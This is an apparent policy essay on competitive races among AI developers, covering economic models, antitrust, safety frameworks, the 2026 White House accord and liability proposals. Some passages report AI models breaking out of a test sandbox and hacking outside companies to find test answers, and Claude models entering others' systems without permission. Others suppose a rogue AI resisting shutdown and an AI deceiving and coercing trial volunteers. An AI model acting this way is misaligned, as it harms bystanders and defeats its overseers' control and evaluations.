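|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

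Four developers already put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research, so a fifth cannot make them hurry more.

The research shares, takeoff periods and risks in the table all assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. Gan made this assumption to isolate how the number of developers affects incentives, but it poorly describes how much danger a fourth company would add.

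The last column is based on the opposite assumption, that each developer creates the same danger however many others there are. A newcomer then no longer dilutes anyone's responsibility, and the threshold peaks at three developers. Beyond three, each developer is so unlikely to win that most of what it would lose in a catastrophe is the business it keeps whoever wins. The prize then matters relatively less to it, so it may hurry less. In every case Gan calculated, the total danger still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, because more systems can go wrong.

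### What a losing developer still has to lose

A year before the paper on AGI, Polborn, one of its three economists, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that one developer is safest, two are the most reckless, and adding more makes the race less reckless again.

In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser systems are more competitive, but the loosest one determines the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everyone. With N players, the benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The benefit falls because a small advantage is unlikely to change who wins in a large field. Each player's loss from a catastrophe falls much less as players join, because even a player that expects to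 be beaten wants to survive.

Polborn's result holds only if players value winning less than they fear catastrophe. His condition for a stable outcome and Gan's formula with each developer's danger fixed contain the same expression for the temptation to hurry:

(N − 1)R / [N(N + R)]

Here R is the value of the prize divided by the value of surviving without it. The expression is largest when N = 1 + √(1 + R). The worst number of developers is therefore two if R is below 1, three in Gan's baseline, where R is 3, and six if R is 24. As R grows very large, a developer that loses the race has almost nothing left compared with the prize. Catastrophe is then little worse for it than defeat, and every added rival makes it more reckless. The simple game above is that extreme case, since it gives defeat and catastrophe the same value, 0.

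Much of the disagreement about numbers therefore concerns what a developer would lose by not coming first. A developer inside a large, profitable company, such as Google DeepMind, would still have a great deal after coming second, while a startup whose whole value depends on leading in the future would have much less. If executives count their own lives as well as their companies' profits, R is lower for both.

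The identity of the developers can matter more than their number. In Polborn's model, all players end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that values victory most. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. If two cautious developers merged, the one that values victory most would therefore still set the level of recklessness. A newcomer could raise that level if it valued victory more than anyone already in the race.

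Restraint also spreads more easily in a small field. In Gan's model, suppose one of N developers slows down slightly from the racing pace. Its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of the outcome. That is always true with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times as large, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, firms slow down when a rival credibly commits to caution.

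### What developers can see of one another

Knowing how far a rival has progressed is different from knowing whether it has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally take more risks when they know one another's abilities, but in their model the team with the best score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which chance also affects who wins.

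In their model, rivals that learn they are close together cut corners to get ahead, and rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of the rivals' positions makes the race more dangerous. If chance matters more, most rivals see little to gain from cutting corners, and public knowledge usually makes the race safer. The same researchers found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Developers that are behind tend to take the fewest precautions, and each developer has some reason to rely on the others to be careful.

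AI developers already know from public rankings roughly where they stand. Whether this knowledge does harm depends on how decisive a short lead is, which is as uncertain as Gan's contest sensitivity.

There is a stronger case for letting rivals see whether a developer is keeping to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. At those levels, the slowdown can last only if the delay before rivals see a firm's internal progress is short enough. If the danger is low, firms race even when the delay is very short. If it is high, a slowdown can last however long the delay is, although a race is also possible.

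The number of firms may matter less when they can see each other's decisions immediately. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can then stop before disaster, because each knows that if it stops, the other will follow. The same reasoning applies to larger groups, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group in the same position, until the last firm also prefers to stop.

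### If every finding were public

Developers could also share the discoveries themselves. If each one immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, all of them would work from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest incentive would disappear.

The hazard externality also disappears. With three developers, extra work by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same extra work by all three, so it brings that developer's profits forward by a third as much and adds a third as much danger. Each developer therefore faces the same tradeoff between profit and danger as it would under a common rule, and in Gan's model the pace falls to the one such a rule would set.

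Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- They come late. In his baseline, a developer that is three months ahead has odds about 25% better against a level rival, so a delay in publication restores part of the contest.
- Developers keep some research private, which gives them a way to pull ahead again.
- Foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. Gan's model leaves them out.

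Most Chinese companies release open-weight models, but this is only partial publication, because the files do not reveal everything about how the companies trained the models or what they have learned since. Complete publication would also be hard to sustain, because each developer would gain by reading everyone else's findings while withholding its own best one. Publishing a finding that removes a developer's lead may also help a criminal or a hostile state. Gan's model leaves out this risk because the only danger it includes is loss of control.

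Publishing only safety research avoids most of these problems, but competition would reduce the benefit. Suppose shared results made each month of safety research 25% more productive. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But the racing developers respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

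### What concentration costs

By Gan's formula, a single developer would choose the same pace as three developers under a common rule. This holds only if it has no foreign rivals either, because they would limit how long it could delay.

A sole developer may also accept a great deal of danger, since it weighs only its own losses. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival never advances continues until the extra profit from going further no longer outweighs the risk to its own business. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, that firm stops only after running a 44% chance of disaster, while two evenly matched firms could continue until the chance reached 78%.

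Economies of scale may reduce the number of developers even without government intervention. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards concentration, but with intense competition just behind the frontier. A dominant developer would therefore still have competitors that could catch up if it slowed down.

Monopoly also has its usual harms, including higher prices and worse products. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues that the prospect of market power also encourages innovation, so action against it could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. That is a reasonable warning about products, but the profits that reward innovation also give developers a reason to hurry, which is a problem for anyone worried about a race.

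*Should there be just one western AGI project* also identifies political drawbacks to having a single project. No other Western developer could check its power, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and China might speed up in response. It is unclear how a single project would affect security against theft.

A single developer also means a single approach to safety, and how much this matters depends on how catastrophes happen. Suppose each developer's system has an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong. If one failure is enough to ruin everyone, the chance of ruin is 27% with three developers and 10% with one. If the other systems can contain a failure, ruin requires all three to fail, and the chance is 0.1%.

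The second calculation is attractive but fragile, because developers that use similar methods may fail in similar ways. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike, although competition can also lead firms to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. The first calculation is more relevant to a rogue AI that could take control before anyone responded. Having several developers offers more protection against dangers that build up slowly enough for others to notice and fix.

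### Mergers, market power and agreements between rivals

The models give only limited support for relaxing merger rules. In Gan's table, going from five developers to four doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, and going from four to three lowers it by six percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from going from three to two, where the ordinary objections to a merger are strongest. A common rule for three developers would lower the chance far more, to 6%, without removing a competitor.

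Gan's figures also make a merger look better than it would be, because his model removes the third developer's computing power along with the developer. In a real merger, the remaining companies would have that computing power. If two developers shared it equally and kept the same research share, his formula for research speed implies a takeoff period of about 25 months instead of 28. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for pooled resources and still find that fewer firms are better in some conditions, but Polborn's results suggest that a merger leaving two rivals could make matters worse.

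Antitrust law could also slow the race by making winning less valuable. In Gan's baseline, the prize for winning is half of the industry's total value. If it were a quarter and nothing else changed, capability research would fall from 50% to 8.4% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. This reduction is slightly larger than the one from removing one of the three developers. Strict limits on how a dominant developer may use its position would shrink the prize. Rules that let customers switch easily would also help, because an early lead would then matter less.

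Such limits work only if developers expect them while they are still racing, so the timing of a breakup matters too. Breaking up a leading developer during the race would divide the same resources among more racers, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find dangerous. A credible threat to break up the eventual winner would make winning less attractive from the start, but it would also reduce the incentive to invest in useful AI, which is the objection in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*.

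Agreements between developers raise a different legal problem because they may violate antitrust law. American courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal, but for many other agreements they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this rule to qualifying research ventures and to work on industry standards. He argues that his results support treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though the results do not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

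Unlike an ordinary cartel, which restricts supply, a slower pace of development could give customers more computing power. In Gan's model, racing developers leave 45% of their computing power for customers, compared with about 95% under a common rule. Customers would get more service from today's models but wait longer for better ones. The model contains no prices, so it can't be used to determine whether customers would gain overall.

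The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns. The accord does not limit the speed of development, so the signatories may run a legal risk without gaining the benefit that matters most in Gan's model. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Companies that wanted protection from newcomers would ask for similar rules, so a court or regulator would have to judge an agreement by its terms. A speed limit open to every developer, with no terms on prices or customers, would be easier to defend than a private arrangement among the leaders.

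Developers that agree to slow down must share some information, because any of them could gain a lead by secretly speeding up while the others comply. Competition authorities have reason to distrust these exchanges, since companies that know one another's plans can also coordinate on prices. An outside evaluator could inspect each developer and report only whether it has kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would then know whether the others were complying without seeing their methods, product plans or prices.

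## Whether the market rewards safety and companies restrain themselves

Developers would have less need for an agreement to slow down if each profited from its own caution. In Gan's model, safety lowers the chance of disaster but doesn't attract customers. Defenders of the market disagree, arguing that customers avoid products that harm them, so a developer with a careless record should lose sales. They add that developers have a reason to be careful because a good reputation is slow to build and easy to lose, and that rivals gain by exposing one another's failures. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

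If the defenders are right, a developer that cuts back on testing to finish sooner loses part of what it hoped to gain by finishing first. The size of that loss depends on who is harmed when a system fails and whether buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

### Buyers who bear the cost of accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models part of this defence. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The supplier loses nothing directly, but it still has a reason to make the model safer, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the supplier can bargain for a share of the saving through its fee.

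The supplier first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains over fees. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit sold, leaving aside the fee, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the supplier's safety training, measured in examples, and k is the agency's own. b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and a covers all other costs. β sets how quickly accidents fall as training grows. ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how well the supplier's general training carries over to the agency's business. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the supplier's examples do as much good as 10 of the agency's.

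Competition among the agencies raises their spending on safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, but some of those sales are taken from the other agencies, so they are no gain to the industry as a whole. If the agencies' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and there are two agencies, 25 cents of every dollar that one gains by cutting its costs comes from the other. With five agencies, 57 cents comes from the other four. If doubling safety training also halves the remaining accident costs, each of the two agencies provides 15% more training than they would choose together, and each of the five provides 53% more.

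The wish to take business from rivals makes developers hurry in Gan's model but makes buyers careful in Tsoy's. This is because an agency in Tsoy's model wins customers by having fewer accidents and gains nothing from being early.

But more competitors do not necessarily mean more safety, because they also shrink each agency's sales, and with them the savings from a safer chatbot. With the numbers above, each agency's chatbot gets about 17% less safety training when there are five agencies than when there are two, even though the amount exceeds the joint optimum by more.

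The supplier has a weaker incentive to do safety training than the agencies because it keeps only part of what they save. If it gets half the gain from each bargain, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. As long as the agencies make up the difference, their chatbots end up just as safe, but at a higher cost. The supplier's low spending can leave the chatbots less safe than the industry would want only if the agencies add no safety training of their own.

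Tsoy also sketches a market with several suppliers and concludes that competition among them would lower fees without changing anyone's spending on safety. This kind of competition matters most for a capability race, but in the model no supplier gains by arriving first, and AI never gives one agency enough of an advantage to drive out the rest. Tsoy covers only what he calls "lower-impact errors", not catastrophic risks. For such errors, which buyers notice and pay for, the model gives a good reason to expect the market to reward safety.

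### Early release when failure is costly

The model by Choi and colleagues has a harsher form of market discipline. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If a firm releases an unsafe system, everyone finds out. The firm pays damages and withdraws, and a rival with a safe system gets the whole market.

This punishment is not always enough to prevent an early release. Suppose each system has a 52% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one would earn in the same period. Releasing now is then a losing bet in the first period. Suppose also that waiting one period would allow a perfect test, so the firms would earn the most together if both waited. What they do depends on how much of the market the first to release would keep after a safe rival arrived. If the two systems are moderately likely to share the same flaws (a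 correlation of 0.5), the results are:

- At 70% of the market, both firms release untested systems.
- At 60%, each releases early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait.
- At 55%, both wait.

Customers who stay with the first product they adopt therefore contribute to the problem. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why they might stay. For example, a personal AI assistant learns its user's habits, and the user would lose that personalization by switching. User data can also help the early firm improve its product.

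In the model, firms cannot spend more on making their systems safe, which is the decision Tsoy studies. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm. A company can switch off a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, and a rogue AI might resist being switched off. In those cases, the danger would become known too late for the market to respond.

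### Harm that customers do not feel

Markets cope with some harms to outsiders better than others. If a workshop's machines keep the neighbours awake, the owner can pay them or move the machines, because only a few people need to agree. A city's smog affects too many people for them to bargain, but a single government can measure and limit it. Greenhouse gases cross borders, so even a determined government can do little alone. The risk of an AI catastrophe would be harder still to manage. The profits are large and immediate, while the catastrophe might come years later. Experts disagree about whether it will come at all, and few politicians can judge the technical arguments.

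Someone who trusts markets in most industries can therefore still expect them to fail here if they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. But if the danger is small, or first appears as minor accidents that buyers notice, ordinary incentives are more likely to work.

An incident in July 2026 shows two of the gaps. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* identifies Modal Labs as a second victim.

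The victims suffered as bystanders, not as buyers of the models that attacked them. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers could not have punished the company by refusing to buy it. Much of the danger from a rogue AI could likewise arise inside a developer's own systems, before anything goes on sale.

Customers also knew less than the company did, and buyers cannot avoid a supplier because of warnings they have never seen. A travel agency can see that its chatbot gives bad advice, but it can hardly check what happens in a developer's tests. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

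Reputation did have some effect afterwards. OpenAI published an account of the breach, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed their own incidents. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Companies may disclose incidents because they want to be trusted, but they also have less to lose by disclosing what others could reveal. For example, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

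Reputation restrains a company because people can refuse to deal with it again. A catastrophe large enough to destroy the company or its customers would remove that restraint.

Employees' fears are a weak restraint on a company. An engineer who thinks the work is dangerous may stay anyway, reasoning that someone else would do the job almost as well. A chief executive, who decides how much of the company's computing power goes to making models more capable, has less of an excuse. Leaders' conduct is therefore a better test of a company's self-restraint than employees' worries.

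### Safety frameworks and the careless rival

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before going further. The frameworks also address the possibility that a rival will be less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework states that the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic once promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it rewrote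 its Responsible Scaling Policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

These provisions are direct evidence that competition affects how much safety a company will promise. They also have a reasonable defence, which is that if criminals can already get a dangerous capability from one developer, a second developer protects few people by withholding it. That defence is weaker for rogue AI, since each additional system may bring its own chance of failure.

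Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, often with little knowledge of what they do internally. If one company lowers its safety requirements because of a rival, a third company may treat that as a reason to lower its own.

OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its framework, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July breach may have reached that level, Nolan writes, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. Such a pledge is hard to enforce when the company that would have to pause also decides whether the condition has been met.

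OpenAI did show real restraint after the breach, and no law aimed specifically at AI required it to. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. But any company whose software had just broken into another firm would need to secure its systems before carrying on, so the pause does not show that OpenAI would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

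OpenAI also had to consider the government. Nolan reports that earlier in the summer, officials had made the company delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. A company that expects officials to step in has less to lose by restraining itself first.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 a week later (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

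The statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

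It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party checking that every company complied. Some went further as individuals. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios.

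The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, and it contradicts the idea that customers' demand for safety already provides enough restraint. These people know what the companies do in private, and many of them probably hold shares that would lose value in a slowdown. The statement is weaker evidence that their employers would stop if they could. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a request for future tools while it continues to train new models and leaves the next step to the government.

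The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative, so it did not come purely from the industry. But the signatories were self-selected, and employees who thought the danger was exaggerated or expected the market to deal with it had no reason to sign.

Even at Anthropic, which is known for its commitment to safety, people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the company in February 2026. Choi and colleagues cite his resignation letter, but it does not establish that commercial pressure changed any particular decision.

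### Investors

Shareholders could push a company toward caution, because they lose money if an accident ruins it, or toward speed, because they also lose if a rival gets ahead. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic is cautious. But investors could read it and still want the shares.

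Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. He may have had other reasons to wait, and OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Investors might weaken the race if they own shares in all the leading developers, because they gain little when one developer wins at another's expense and lose if a catastrophe harms them all. They should prefer a slower pace, for the same reason that the developers would under a common rule. Ownership is already broad in one sense, since a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI, according to Axios. But Axios treats this as an obstacle to a slowdown, because many people would lose money if the boom ended. Broad ownership would also do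 little to restrain a founder who controls a company's votes, or a developer that has few public shareholders.

### The White House accord

The industry's most formal act of self-restraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump ordered the government that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine, he signed the accord with executives from six companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

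The document calls itself a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of it. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
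2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord provides for the regular meetings on safety standards. It also says that turning the measures into law may make sense over time, and that the companies will carry them out whether or not they have to.

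The agreement contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. It does not limit how fast a company may develop more capable models or how much computing power it may use, so under Gan's model it will not slow the race. It does not bind developers that did not sign, including every Chinese developer. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

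The accord could still reduce danger at a given speed of development. Its first layer applies during training, before any customer is involved, so it covers the kind of failure that happened at OpenAI in July. It is also harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor than from one that hears only from the chief executive.

Outside audits could also address one of the market's weaknesses by giving buyers information they cannot gather themselves. The accord only partly addresses this weakness. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a buyer may be unable to compare one company's result with another's. The auditors also report to the company's own board, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid offending it, a familiar problem in financial accounting.

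The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies would have done on their own. Most large developers already ran tests and had internal safety teams, and the text leaves them much freedom in how to meet the new commitments. They may have signed because they wanted the controls, because they hoped to avoid stricter laws, or because they did not want to refuse a president whose officials could delay their products. Better evidence will come when an auditor finds a serious problem and the company must choose between fixing it and releasing on schedule.

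### What experts expect

Experts asked about these risks in late 2025 did not expect existing practices to be enough. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from around the world to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons.

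One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that AI developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 7% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

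| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The first column counts against the defence of the market, because the experts saw a large danger even under existing practices, which included whatever customers, reputation and voluntary frameworks were achieving in 2025. The second column is more hopeful, since it implies that affordable measures could remove more than half of the danger from competition. But the study did not specify the measures, so some experts may have imagined better tests by each company, and others binding rules for all of them.

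There are other reasons to read the percentages cautiously. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy, all much lower bars than human extinction. The answers are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The margin for competitive dynamics is roughly five percentage points either way. That category also covers races between governments, so not all of the 16.6% can be attributed to markets.

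The experts generally rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to the 24 risks, and developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, because developers risk lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage but mostly escape the direct harm. Yet they assigned the greatest responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients also depend on precautions that other people take. In those industries, mandatory standards and legal liability make up for much of what customers cannot do to protect themselves.

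## Property rights, liability and insurance as restraints

Most of the people a rogue AI would harm are neither customers of its developer, who can stop buying, nor investors, who can sell. A strict property-rights order would protect them by treating exposure to serious danger without consent as a kind of theft. A factory owner whose lead dust drifts into a neighbour's house has to pay for the damage, and will switch to another metal or close if the bill is high enough. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system might kill people would have to pay them enough to accept the risk, or stop building it.

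### Payment in advance

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares based a proposal on this argument and called it "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the victims of the few who cause accidents. It does nothing to discourage developers from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell a policy against extinction very cheaply. Soares would instead have the developer pay every person it endangers, in proportion to the danger, before it goes ahead. Those people would keep the money if nothing went wrong.

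The name is a little misleading, because the payment is closer to a fee for permission than a way to pass risk to an insurer. Airliners have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses they fly over, and Soares notes that a strict libertarian could ask for a very small payment in return. Airlines would then save money by making aircraft safer, as AI developers would by making their systems safer. AI developers would also owe the fee before they knew whether they had won the race. If they faced only lawsuits after an accident, they could hope to be rich, bankrupt or beyond the reach of any court by then.

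### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

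No developer could pay this. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. At Jones's price, all 340 million lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so Anthropic's entire value would cover a risk of only about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Its cash and short-term investments, about $131 billion in June according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, would cover a risk of about one in 26,000.

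| Risk of death for every American | Payment per person | Total | Compared with Anthropic's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 19 times its market value |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | About twice its market value |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $340 billion | 2.6 times its cash and short-term investments |
| 0.001% | $100 | $34 billion | A quarter of its cash and short-term investments |

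The charge would therefore effectively ban very dangerous projects and heavily tax mildly dangerous ones. It also roughly measures the hazard externality. A company that considers only its own $1.75 trillion would count a 1% chance of ruin as a $17.5 billion loss. The charge for the same risk is about 1,900 times as much.

These sums take the price people accept for a small risk and scale it up to a large one. Someone who would accept $100 for a risk of one in 100,000 might want far more than $100,000 for a risk of one in 100, and some people would refuse any amount. The total also leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people received the same $100,000 for a 1% risk, the total would be $820 trillion. Valuing lives in poorer countries less would reduce that sum, though many people would find that hard to defend. The 1% is Jones's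 cautious baseline for the danger from AI over roughly a decade, and a single new model might add much less.

Jones uses the figures to ask what society should spend on making AI safer, rather than what developers owe. In his baseline, where spending could remove at most half of the risk, the best amount is 15.8% of national income a year for ten years. If the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. A developer facing a charge can also reduce the danger by waiting.

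### Counting benefits as payment

AI might also save lives, and a developer could ask to deduct the value of those lives from what it owes. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone but would lower each person's risk of dying from disease by 0.9 percentage points over the next 20 years. With a full deduction, the developer owes only for the remaining 0.1%, which is $3.4 trillion. If the reduction is a full percentage point, the developer owes nothing. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

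However, the developer should get credit only for benefits that people would not have received anyway. If a more careful rival would deliver the same cures two years later, the first developer has added only two years of benefit. If the benefit is spread evenly over the 20 years, those two years are worth 0.09 percentage points, and the bill is still about $31 trillion. In a race, several developers are usually close behind the leader, and each can claim credit only for its head start.

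A developer might also offer everyone a share of its future profits instead of cash. The developer would pay nothing if the system killed everyone. Unless the share rises with the risk, the offer also gives the developer no reason to be more careful at a given speed, although it would weaken the incentive to win the contest by making victory less valuable.

### Payment after harm

The law professor Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts should provide most of this restraint through tort law, under which victims sue people who have harmed them. He would add strict liability, larger damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance. He presented the same framework in February 2026, in a talk listed as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

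Under the usual negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which means identifying a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not building the system does not count as such a precaution, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's legal article. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

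Strict liability also encourages safety research. A company that can escape liability by following established practice has little reason to look for anything better. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it saves money by inventing a new precaution. Weil thinks this matters because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a regulator has no adequate set of rules to impose.

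His second measure would charge developers for the risk of disasters so large that no court could make them pay afterwards. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit volunteers, and secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, so the ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay this too, as punitive damages of $20 million to each victim.

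American law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, judges dislike awards many times the actual harm (200 times, in this example), and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never occurred. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules but that legislation could settle the matter sooner. A rule that emerges from ten years of lawsuits would come too late, because developers need to expect to pay the damages before they build the system. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, has its own liability clause.

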